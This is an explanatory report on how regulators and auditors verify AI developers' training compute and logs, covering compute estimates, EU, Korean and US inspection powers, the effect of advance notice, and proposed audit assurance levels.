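# Inspecting and auditing AI developers' training compute and logs, and the effect of prior notice

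## What an inspection of an AI developer tries to establish

An inspection of an AI developer is an outside check on how much computing power the developer used, what it trained with that power, and whether its records of both are true. The inspector may work for a regulator, a treaty body or a private audit firm. Laws in the European Union and California, and from January 2027 in New York, impose duties for models trained with more than a set amount of computation, which developers measure themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warned in *Verification of Frontier AI* that such self-reporting does not replace outside verification, some of which an inspection can supply. An inspection's usefulness depends partly on what the developer knew in advance, because notice gives it time to prepare.

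### A training run and its traces

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the process that sets them. Software feeds the model text in short pieces called tokens, the model predicts each next token, and the software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, called the loss. This repeats over trillions of tokens, and the whole process is called a training run. Pre-training on a broad mass of text comes first and has usually taken most of the arithmetic. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning follow, and make the model better at particular work. The share taken by these later stages is growing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts it at about 20% of the training compute for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

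Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A large run needs thousands of AI chips, also called accelerators, in a data center with a fast network between them. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for its Llama 3.1 405B model, and xAI had 100,000 in a single cluster in Memphis by July 2024. Some developers own their data centers, while others rent from cloud companies such as Amazon or Microsoft. Runs typically last two to four months.

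A training run of this size leaves many traces. Someone had to buy the chips, and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones. The chips use a lot of electricity, need a lot of cooling equipment, and constantly exchange data over the internal network during the run. The developer's systems keep training logs, which record job times, chips used, loss and settings. Hardware fails often (Erben and colleagues give one failure about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips), so developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, so that they can restart from them.

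Other evidence includes chip invoices, cloud bills and electricity bills. The EU requires providers to document the computing resources, training time and known or estimated energy use of their models. A fair number of employees also know what happened.

### Three claims to test

An inspector can use these traces to test three claims:

- The developer's figure for training compute is right.
- The run it declared is the run that took place, with the stated data, code and settings.
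- It has no undeclared chips and carried out no undeclared runs.

A developer can be honest about one of these and dishonest about another. It might report the total correctly but misdescribe the data, or document one model carefully but not disclose a second.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in much the same way, but separates undeclared activity into unreported work at known data centers and data centers that are themselves unreported. For known sites, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspector checks it, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

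Ruling out a hidden training run gets harder as sites grow. A run of 10^25 FLOP, on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, takes about 7 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 such chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, so a developer could hide a run of that size there only if nearly a third of them went unexplained. At a site with 100,000 chips, a little over 3% would be enough.

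To find hidden sites, Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret buildings, partly because advances in distributed training may make it possible to train one model across several smaller data centers, of perhaps 5,000 chips each. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a violator might combine hidden and monitored sites, doing restricted research on a secret cluster and then using the results on a large monitored one, which has the compute for the heavy training. An inspector could therefore find the declared run in perfect order without learning where its methods came from.

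### Two estimates of training compute

There are two standard ways to calculate training compute, and they need different information. The hardware estimate starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the utilization, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips really reach. Utilization stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models, and about 10^15 operations per second as the peak speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Take 10,000 such chips at 40% utilization for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

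10,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The other estimate starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. Running a token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter, and working backward to find the adjustments costs about four. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens:

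6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The European Commission (2025) gives both formulas in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for models able to perform a wide range of tasks. It lets providers choose the method and accepts an error of 30% either way. For Llama 3.1 405B, the shortcut with the 6 gives 3.8 × 10^25, close to the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation that allows for long texts.

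The estimate based on the chips and the estimate based on the model may disagree. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two without anyone cheating, and they treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. If the chips did far more arithmetic than the model accounts for, the surplus went into experiments, other models, work repeated after crashes, or an undeclared run. If the model needed more arithmetic than the declared chips could supply, the developer may have used other chips, but there are also innocent explanations. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so a developer that counts all of them will overstate the total. A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, so an inspector who assumes the wrong format will be off by about a factor of two.

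The range between two and ten is awkward because a developer with a reason to lie may well land in it. Bringing the example run below 10^25 FLOP means understating it by a factor of a little over three. On the hardware side, the developer could claim a utilization below 13%, which is outside the usual range, or 3,200 chips instead of 10,000. An inspector with an honest model estimate would notice the mismatch, but not if the developer had falsified both estimates so that they agreed. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a provider's own figures cannot detect fraudulent reporting. Detecting it requires access to the hardware, to count chips or measure power.

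Even then, the compute an inspector measures may differ from the compute the law counts. The Commission wants providers to include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, all 100 count. (Erben and colleagues would have excluded reusable synthetic data.) The Commission excludes failed experiments, evaluations, and the training of a "teacher" model from which the new model learns. A chip's utilization figure doesn't show what the compute was used for, and it can't separate two jobs that share the chip. An inspector working from chips and electricity therefore gets something closer to an upper limit, and needs the developer's own logs to work out the legal figure.

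### The legal thresholds

The EU's threshold is lower. Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that the amending regulation of July 2026 did not change this number. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

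California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher. The statute, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. New York's RAISE Act originally combined the same threshold with a requirement that compute cost more than $100 million. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, from MultiState, reports that the final version follows California's definition of a covered model. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed that version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

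The example run uses about three times the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a third of the American threshold of 10^26. Its cluster would pass the first on the 29th day and reach the second after about 290 days. A 30% error would not change how either law treats the run. For a run declared at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the same error would decide whether the EU's extra duties apply, so inspectors have the most reason to scrutinize figures just below a threshold. California's legislature seems to have recognized this difficulty, since it requires the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its annual review of the definitions, whether parties other than the developer can verify them.

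### Kinds of notice

An *announced* inspection is a visit whose date the developer learns beforehand. A *short-notice* inspection gives the developer only hours or a few days of warning, to leave little time for concealment. An *unannounced* inspection comes with no warning. The legal right of entry determines which of these an inspector may use.

All three terms describe what the inspector did, but the developer may know more than the inspector told it. An *anticipated* inspection is one that nobody announced but that the developer could predict, even without a leak. For example, a provider that has just notified the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP has good reason to expect questions, and so does a company whose auditor comes every spring.

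### What a warned developer could alter, and how fast

How much a warning helps a developer with something to hide depends on which trace the inspector plans to examine. Nobody appears to have measured how long it takes to change such traces at a data center, so the times below are rough estimates based on what each change would physically involve.

| Trace | What the developer could do | Time needed |
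|---|---|---|
| Running jobs, with their network traffic and power draw | Stop or replace them | Minutes |
| Training logs on its own systems | Edit or delete them | Minutes to hours |
| Checkpoints and training data | Delete them | Hours; a convincing false set takes much longer |
| Staff knowledge | Brief people or keep them away | Hours to days |
| Chips and servers | Move them | Days or more |
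| Buildings, power supply, cooling plant | Very little | Months, if at all |
| Records of chip sellers, utilities and cloud companies | Nothing without their help | Does not apply |

Logs carry the most detail about which run took place, but they are also among the easiest things to change. The main protection has to be in place before the developer is warned of an inspection. The developer can either lodge copies of its logs with someone else or publish or deposit a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes a record's content without revealing it, so that later edits can be detected.

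Deleting a log is cruder than editing it and leaves a gap in the record. The rules determine whether that gap counts against the developer. Baker and colleagues point out that a regime can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as nuclear non-proliferation does. The same presumption could cover missing logs. Without it, a developer may reasonably decide that deleting an incriminating log is worth the embarrassment.

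Hardware takes longer to remove. AI servers commonly hold eight accelerators each, so the example cluster fills about 1,250 servers, and moving that many takes vehicles, labor and another building with enough power. The emptied hall would still have its cooling plant and grid connection. A week's warning therefore makes it much less difficult to establish whether a site *could* have carried out the declared run than to establish what its chips were computing last month. Warning also affects some evidence about power use more than other evidence. The developer controls how much power the site draws during the visit, but the utility holds the meter readings for the past quarter.

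Employees fall somewhere in between. A manager can rehearse people before an interview but cannot make them forget what they know. Baker and colleagues think the value of interviews and whistleblower programs depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are, and how well they lie. Advance warning gives accomplices time to agree on a story, but it also lets more people learn that there is something to hide.

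Third parties' records are often the safest evidence. Cloud companies already keep data on their customers' workloads for billing and performance monitoring, and a developer that rents its chips cannot easily edit those records. Erben and colleagues see two weaknesses in this evidence. First, some developers and cloud providers are closely integrated or belong to the same company, so the provider's records are hardly independent. Second, about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so a European inspector may need another government's help to see the records.

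## Legal powers to enter premises and demand records

Inspectors need legal authority to examine a developer's chips and logs, and laws grant the right to demand documents much more often than the right to enter a building. The European Union's AI Act grants both, but its right of entry applies to AI systems, while its threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the models underneath them. The right of entry, the EU's strongest inspection power, therefore doesn't directly cover a model's training compute.

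### Article 75a and the right of entry

The Act uses "AI system" for something people can use, such as a chatbot, and "general-purpose AI model" for the trained network inside it. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models and some systems, has different powers over each.

Its powers over systems come mainly from Article 75a, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the Act in July 2026. They cover systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model or on a model from the same corporate group, with exceptions for some regulated sectors. They also cover AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines.

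Much of Article 75a rests on an older law about product safety. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) equips "market surveillance authorities", the national bodies that check whether toys, machines and other goods on sale meet EU rules. Its Article 14(4) lets them carry out unannounced on-site inspections and enter premises, land or vehicles that a business uses for its trade. Article 75a gives the AI Office the same powers and sets out what its officials may do during an inspection:

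- enter the company's business premises, land or property in the Union;
- examine books, data and other relevant material, whatever medium holds them;
- take copies;
- question staff and representatives, and record the answers;
- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires.

The AI Office may also inspect remotely. The article doesn't describe how, but a remote inspection of training records would presumably use a connection the company provides. The company would then know about the inspection and have some control over what officials see.

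The Commission has no police force, so if a company obstructs a visit, the national authority has to help and can call in the police. The AI Office can also charge a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until it submits to an inspection ordered by formal decision. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day.

Some member states require a judge's permission before officials enter business premises. Under Article 75a, the judge may check only that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive. To do so, the judge may ask what the AI Office suspects and how serious the suspected breach is, but may not demand the case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision. The same split between national judges and the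 Court has applied in EU competition cases since the Court's 2002 *Roquette Frères* judgment.

The judge's role also affects whether the AI Office could inspect companies at random, the way a tax authority picks returns to audit. The AI Office needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to open a formal investigation, but Article 75a doesn't attach that condition to an inspection. Where a judge has to authorize entry, though, the AI Office may have to explain what it suspects, and having picked the company at random would be a weak justification. Random inspections seem easier to carry out in countries that don't require a warrant, or at companies that let inspectors in voluntarily.

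### Orders to keep data

Seals work for paper files and locked rooms, but a seal on the door of a server hall won't stop an administrator in another country from deleting logs over the network. Article 75a addresses this with a retention order, which requires a company to keep all the data and documents that the AI Office considers necessary for assessing compliance.

A retention order can't recover anything the company has already deleted, and it alerts the company to the AI Office's interest. If the office sends the order a month before a visit, the company has a month's warning. The office could avoid this by serving the order on arrival, or by giving every large developer the same order long before it suspects any of them, so that receiving one isn't a sign of suspicion.

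Retention matters even more because the AI Office has five years from the date of an infringement to impose a fine, and longer if the infringement continues. A developer that routinely deletes its training logs after six months, with no intent to hide anything, would have destroyed them well before that period ended.

### Who learns of an inspection, and when

Article 75a sets no notice period for the company. It does require the AI Office to inform several parties, at different times.

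| Who | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| The national authority where the company or its legal representative is based | That an inspection will take place | Before the inspection, with no minimum interval |
| A judge, where national law requires one | The planned measures and the reasons for them | Before entry |
| The company | The subject, the purpose, the possible fines and its right to go to court | When the AI Office conducts the inspection |
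| The company | That a formal investigation has begun | When the AI Office opens it |

The AI Office may use its powers, including inspection, before it opens a formal investigation, so it can lawfully inspect a company without warning. The company may then first learn of the office's interest when officials arrive. If the office opens an investigation first, it must notify the company, which can then anticipate a visit even if nobody announces the date.

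The duty to inform the national authority creates some risk of a leak. If an American company had its European headquarters in Dublin and its servers in Finland, the AI Office would have to inform the Irish authority and might also need Finnish police and a Finnish judge. Officials in two countries could then know about the visit before the company did. The AI Office doesn't appear to have made an on-site visit under Article 75a yet, so it isn't known how well such visits can be kept secret.

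The AI Office can also ask a national authority to carry out the inspection for it. National law then governs what the officials may do, and its rules on notice could be different.

### Models: requests, access and deadlines

For general-purpose models, the Commission relies on Articles 91 and 92. Article 91 lets it ask a provider for documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, describe the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to a law firm's account republished on Mondaq.

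If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of the model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* requires it to consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, first. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. The Commission then sends a request for access that gives reasons and sets another deadline. To investigate a systemic risk, it can skip the earlier request for documents, but it must still consult the Board and set a deadline for access.

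*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to include the source code, the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while officials interact with it. The European Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a provider can't grant access that is too slow to use.

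None of this amounts to a right to enter premises. Access to hosting infrastructure comes closest, but the provider grants that access after receiving a decision with a time limit. The rules on model evaluations have no equivalent of Article 75a's provisions on entry, seals and police assistance. The Commission could hardly have added a power of entry through an implementing regulation, because such a regulation can only fill in the details of the parent law. According to the *Mondaq* account, a provider that obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

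Hosting infrastructure may also be the wrong place to check training compute, because it runs the finished model for users. The cluster that trained the model may be on another continent, training its successor. Employee-level access is probably more useful, since an engineer's account may reach the job scheduler and the training logs. The Commission would have to show that such access was appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. It would have a reasonable argument, because providers must document their computing resources and an evaluation may assess whether a provider complies with its duties.

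The AI Office could lose evidence about a model if it obtained it on a pretext, for example by entering a company's premises to inspect its chatbot under the power over systems and then copying the model's training logs. Article 75a's restriction on the use of evidence does not seem to prevent this, since it allows use for the purposes of the AI Act, which also contains the duties on models. However, the inspection has to serve the AI Office's tasks concerning systems, and the AI Office must tell the company the inspection's subject. The European Union's amending regulation also contains a recital, or explanatory clause, against using a general power to get around the limits of a more specific one. In a competition case in 2015, the Court of Justice annulled two inspection decisions against the railway company Deutsche Bahn because the Commission had briefed its officials, before an earlier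 visit, on a suspicion outside that visit's stated subject.

A model provider will therefore nearly always know that a check is coming and have ample time to edit its logs. An outside party could detect the edits if it already held copies of the original logs or a cryptographic commitment to them.

### Switching off the logging of the inspector

The implementing regulation preserves one element of surprise by letting the Commission require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access to the model, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

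Without this rule, a provider could watch which questions the officials asked and which parts of the model they examined, then adjust the model before the next session or prepare excuses for its weak points. With the logging off, the provider knows that an evaluation is under way but has a harder time working out what the officials are looking for, so an announced evaluation can include unannounced tests.

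The rule has a security drawback. Access logs help a company notice when someone copies its weights, and they can settle a later dispute about whether an official changed or leaked something. As a compromise, a third party could keep an encrypted log and open it only if such a dispute arose, but the regulation doesn't mention this. The rule covers only records of the Commission's own access, so a provider couldn't use it to justify losing the logs of a training run.

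### Computers outside the Union

Article 75a lets officials enter premises "located in the Union". If a developer trains its models in Texas and keeps a sales and policy office in Dublin, officials could enter only the Dublin office. They could question staff and copy records there, but they couldn't count chips or measure the power going into a data center. To physically check the hardware in Texas, they would need the company's consent or help from the American authorities.

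Article 75a refers to the premises "of the operator concerned", which may not include a data center in the Union where a developer rents hardware from a cloud company. The older regulation on product safety is broader, since it covers premises that a business *uses* for its trade. The AI Office would cite that broader wording, and the developer would cite the recital against getting around specific limits. The courts have not yet settled the question.

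Records are easier to reach across borders than machines. Article 75a covers data on any medium, and an employee in Dublin may be able to open logs stored in Texas. In a case under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, the Commission inspected the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, in April 2024. The companies objected to handing over emails held on servers in China, but in August 2024 the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the Commission's demand. The ruling was interim, not a final judgment on the law, but it suggests that the courts may not let a company defeat a request by storing its records abroad.

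The Commission can send a request under Article 91 to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever in the world the provider is based. It can therefore obtain a self-reported account of a training run in Texas, even though it cannot visit the machines.

### What the first uses were

The AI Office's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues", and it may use its formal powers where these are not sufficient, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page of answers for companies. The Office had been holding such dialogues for a year before August 2026. After a year of these dialogues, a provider usually has a fair idea of the regulator's concerns.

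The first formal step was a round of information requests in August 2026, but accounts differ on the date. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while the *Mondaq* account gives 29 August. The earlier date is much more likely to be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, on the weekend of 29 August, which may explain the later date.

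More than 30 companies received requests. In an interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said around ten were asked about safety and security and around 20 about copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The safety questions also covered outside evaluations of models and monitoring after release. Public accounts of the requests don't mention training compute.

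Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 75a, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but it faces a fine if it answers and misleads the AI Office. But these requests went to model providers, and the *Mondaq* account describes requests under Article 91 as binding, with fines for ignoring them. A provider that treated such a request as optional would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

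In October 2026 the Commission followed with draft rules under Articles 75c and 75d, which cover fines, time limits for imposing them, and a company's access to the evidence against it. These articles concern what happens after an inspection, so the draft did not use the power to inspect.

On 3 February 2026, French investigators searched the Paris offices of X, the social network that carries the Grok chatbot, as part of a criminal investigation. The cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office led the search, with support from Europol, the EU's police agency. Prosecutors need a suspected crime for such a search and collect evidence for a possible trial, so a regulator can't use the same power to check whether a training log is accurate.

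The Commission was also investigating X at the time. It opened the case in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, over Grok and the spread of manipulated sexual images on X, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Neither this investigation nor the French search was an inspection under the AI Act, and neither aimed to measure training compute.

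### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, comes closer than the EU's law to a right of entry for checking compute. Article 40 lets the Minister of Science and ICT demand materials from an AI company and send officials into its workplace to examine books, documents and other items. The minister can do this after a complaint or on suspicion that the company has breached certain duties. These include the safety obligations for AI systems trained above a compute threshold, which the government has set at 10^26 FLOP. Officials could therefore examine the records behind a company's compute figure, at least when they have some reason to doubt it.

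Korea's general law on administrative investigations normally requires written notice seven days before a visit. An agency can skip the notice if it judges that a warning would lead the company to destroy evidence or would otherwise defeat the purpose of the investigation. Training logs fit this exception fairly well. The agency must still justify visiting without notice, whereas Article 75a sets no notice period for the AI Office.

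Korean officials may rarely use the power for a while, because the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines under the Act. The power's territorial reach is also limited, because Korean officials, like European ones, have no right to enter a data center in Texas.

### The United States

American authorities mostly demand records in writing. Before any lawsuit, an agency can issue a civil investigative demand, which orders a company to produce documents, answer questions or give testimony by a set date. The demand does not give the agency a right to enter the company's premises. The company can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a court to enforce it. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI a 20-page civil investigative demand with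 many questions about how the company trained its models. AI developers received further demands of this kind in October 2026.

US federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy or falsify records in order to obstruct a federal investigation. The law applies to individual employees as well as the company, so an engineer asked by a manager to edit a log may fear prosecution more than a fine on the company. The deterrent is weaker if the engineer doesn't expect to be caught.

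State attorneys general play a large part in enforcing the new state laws on frontier AI. They can subpoena records under their general powers, and these subpoenas work much like civil investigative demands. California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties but doesn't create a right to inspect a data center. Illinois also requires developers to undergo independent audits, and federal officials check where exported chips have gone, but neither measure lets a state inspector visit a site to examine a training run.

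The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, would constrain any law allowing American inspectors to enter data centers. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. It added that they could obtain one without telling the owner first, so inspections could still be unannounced. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) is more relevant to records. The Court held that hotels must have a chance to challenge a police demand for their guest registers before being punished for refusing. It also accepted that an officer who reasonably suspected tampering could guard the register until a hearing. A similar arrangement would suit training logs, since a developer could challenge a demand without gaining time to alter the records.

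### Surprise and the objections to it

EU competition authorities have made unannounced visits for decades, and the law firm Orrick (2024) looked to that experience for lessons about the Commission's powers under the AI Act. Under the main text, Regulation 1/2003, officials arrive without warning, often at several companies at once, to look for evidence of cartels. They give no notice because a company that has secretly fixed prices would shred the evidence if it received a letter first. The Commission uses similar powers against technology companies under other laws. The law firm Sorainen (2026) describes an unannounced inspection of the shopping platform Temu in Ireland from 2 to 5 December 2025, under the rules on foreign subsidies.

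The argument for surprise inspections also applies to training logs, perhaps more strongly. Cartel evidence is often spread across several companies' inboxes, so one firm can't erase all of it, while an AI developer may hold the only detailed record of its own training run. Surprise helps much less with evidence the developer can't easily change, such as a building or a utility's meter readings.

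Lawyers for companies object first on grounds of legal privilege, which keeps some communications between lawyer and client confidential. EU competition law protects advice that independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area give on a company's rights of defense. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court of Justice refused to extend this protection to in-house lawyers. Article 75a of the AI Act has no rule of its own on privilege. If the competition rule applied, officials could read an American developer's in-house legal advice on whether a run had crossed the threshold, as well as advice from its outside counsel in California.

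A surprise visit makes legal privilege harder to protect, because nobody has had time to separate privileged papers from the rest. Competition inspectors can seal a disputed document in an envelope and leave the dispute for later. The same method works for a folder of files, so privilege seems to me a reason to delay reading certain documents but a weak reason to announce the visit.

Trade secrets are a more serious worry for AI companies than for most. A copy of the training code or the weights could be worth billions to a competitor, and each copy that leaves the building is another that could be stolen. The implementing regulation for models requires the Commission, before it appoints an outside expert, to look at the expert's contracts with the provider or its rivals over at least the previous 12 months, and at how the expert protects sensitive information. Officials could also read the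 most sensitive files on the company's own machines and copy only what they need. This takes some preparation, which the company can do after officials have secured the records.

A visit also has to be proportionate, and interrupting an AI cluster is expensive. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, sealing a site with 10,000 of them costs $480,000 a day. Copying logs costs far less, so a court would probably want a good reason for stopping the machines. In *Nexans* (2020), the Court of Justice accepted that competition officials could copy data from a company's computers and continue examining it in Brussels. Inspectors of a training run could likewise copy the logs and leave the cluster running.

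The EU has been debating how to update its competition inspections for digital evidence. The Commission published an evaluation of Regulation 1/2003 in 2024 and consulted on a revision in 2025. It is concerned that officials now face huge volumes of data, much of it on phones or in the cloud, with powers designed for paper records. Company lawyers have used the debate to ask for legal privilege to cover in-house counsel and for stronger control by the courts. Article 75a already goes further than the 2003 text by expressly providing for remote inspections and retention orders, but it does not resolve the dispute over privilege.

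Staffing may limit surprise visits more than any of these objections do. Officials who arrive unannounced have to find the right records in an unfamiliar system, possibly with little help from the people who built it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before the amendment passed, cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

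An inspector could reduce the burden by splitting the work into two visits. A small team would arrive without warning, serve a retention order, and copy the logs or take a cryptographic commitment to them. Specialists would come later, on an agreed date, to examine the records with the company's engineers and lawyers present. The company would have time to argue about privilege and secrecy, but any changes it made to the logs after the first visit could be detected. Article 75a seems to allow this for AI systems in the Union, but the Commission would need the provider's cooperation or a new law to do it for the training records of a general-purpose model.

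## Independent audits of AI developers

A private auditor has no legal right to enter a developer's premises or demand its records. It sees what the developer agrees to show, usually under a contract that sets the dates, the scope and what the auditor may publish. The developer tends to choose the auditor and often pays for the audit. The developer therefore nearly always knows about an audit in advance and has usually helped decide what it will cover.

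A company can also voluntarily give auditors access that the law does not require. The European Commission has no right to enter a company's premises to check how it trained a general-purpose model, but the company can let an auditor into the data center, hand over the training logs and make its engineers available. How much an audit proves depends largely on how much access the company grants.

### Four levels of assurance

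*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) so that readers can judge how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute devoted to AI auditing, and several co-authors work for organizations that already evaluate AI models, so some of the people proposing these audits might also carry them out.

| Level | Typical length | Evidence about training | What the audit could still miss |
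|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The company's own statements about its training processes | Undisclosed runs and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training logs, compute allocation records, part of the training data | Undisclosed runs, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed logs and compute accounts with cryptographic proof of their origin, plus the training data | Collusion among several parties, compromised monitoring or hardware |
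| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure, hardware checks, short-notice and unannounced visits | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor queries the model from outside, reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews a few key staff. The auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. An AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the company's own safety tests, interviews staff across several departments and compares written policy with what people actually do, but still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor.

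An AAL-2 auditor receives compute allocation records but can't rule out an undisclosed training run. The developer supplies the records, and without an independent count of the chips, the auditor can't tell whether the records cover all of them. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about compute on trust.

At AAL-3, the auditor may examine any system or decision, and someone other than the audited company has to pay. The auditor could then report that the compute accounts rule out an undisclosed run above an agreed size. At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company will exploit every opportunity to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would check the hardware, destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report unaccounted-for compute. AAL-4 is meant for uses such as an agreement between the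 United States and China.

An AAL-1 audit is estimated to cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. These estimates are loose, but even the highest is small compared with the cost of a large training run.

### Why the highest level is out of reach

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, partly because an auditor has to know that nothing important is missing. An employee can carry a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick, and the remaining records may still look complete. Closing such gaps would require reliable compute accounting and "proof of training", a way to show that a particular run produced a particular model.

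Secrecy is another obstacle, because the records that would reassure an outsider also contain the developer's most valuable methods. Cryptography could in principle let a company prove a statement about a training run without revealing the run, but current techniques need too much computation for the largest models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software for evaluations in which each side keeps its material secret from the other, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. Audit results can also go out of date within a day if the company changes a model or starts a new run, so the top two levels need continuous monitoring.

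Despite these obstacles, a developer could already sign a contract allowing auditors to visit without notice. The auditors could count servers and question staff, but they would lack trustworthy tools to determine what the chips had computed.

The authors thought AAL-4 might be ready in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon, which looks optimistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure counters on the chips, and another four years to install enough of them. On that schedule, the counters would not be widespread before late 2031. AAL-4 doesn't strictly depend on them, but without them an auditor would have to rely more on logs, power readings and people.

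### Illinois's audit duty

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Its governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

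The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires such a company to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the company to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and avoid materially misleading statements about any of these matters.

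The Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. It doesn't mention compute records, training logs or unannounced visits. An auditor could probably still ask for logs when one of the company's promises depends on them. For example, if the plan said the company would repeat its safety tests whenever training compute doubled, the auditor would need to know the compute. But Section 10 doesn't require the company to publish a compute figure, so the question may never come up in many audits.

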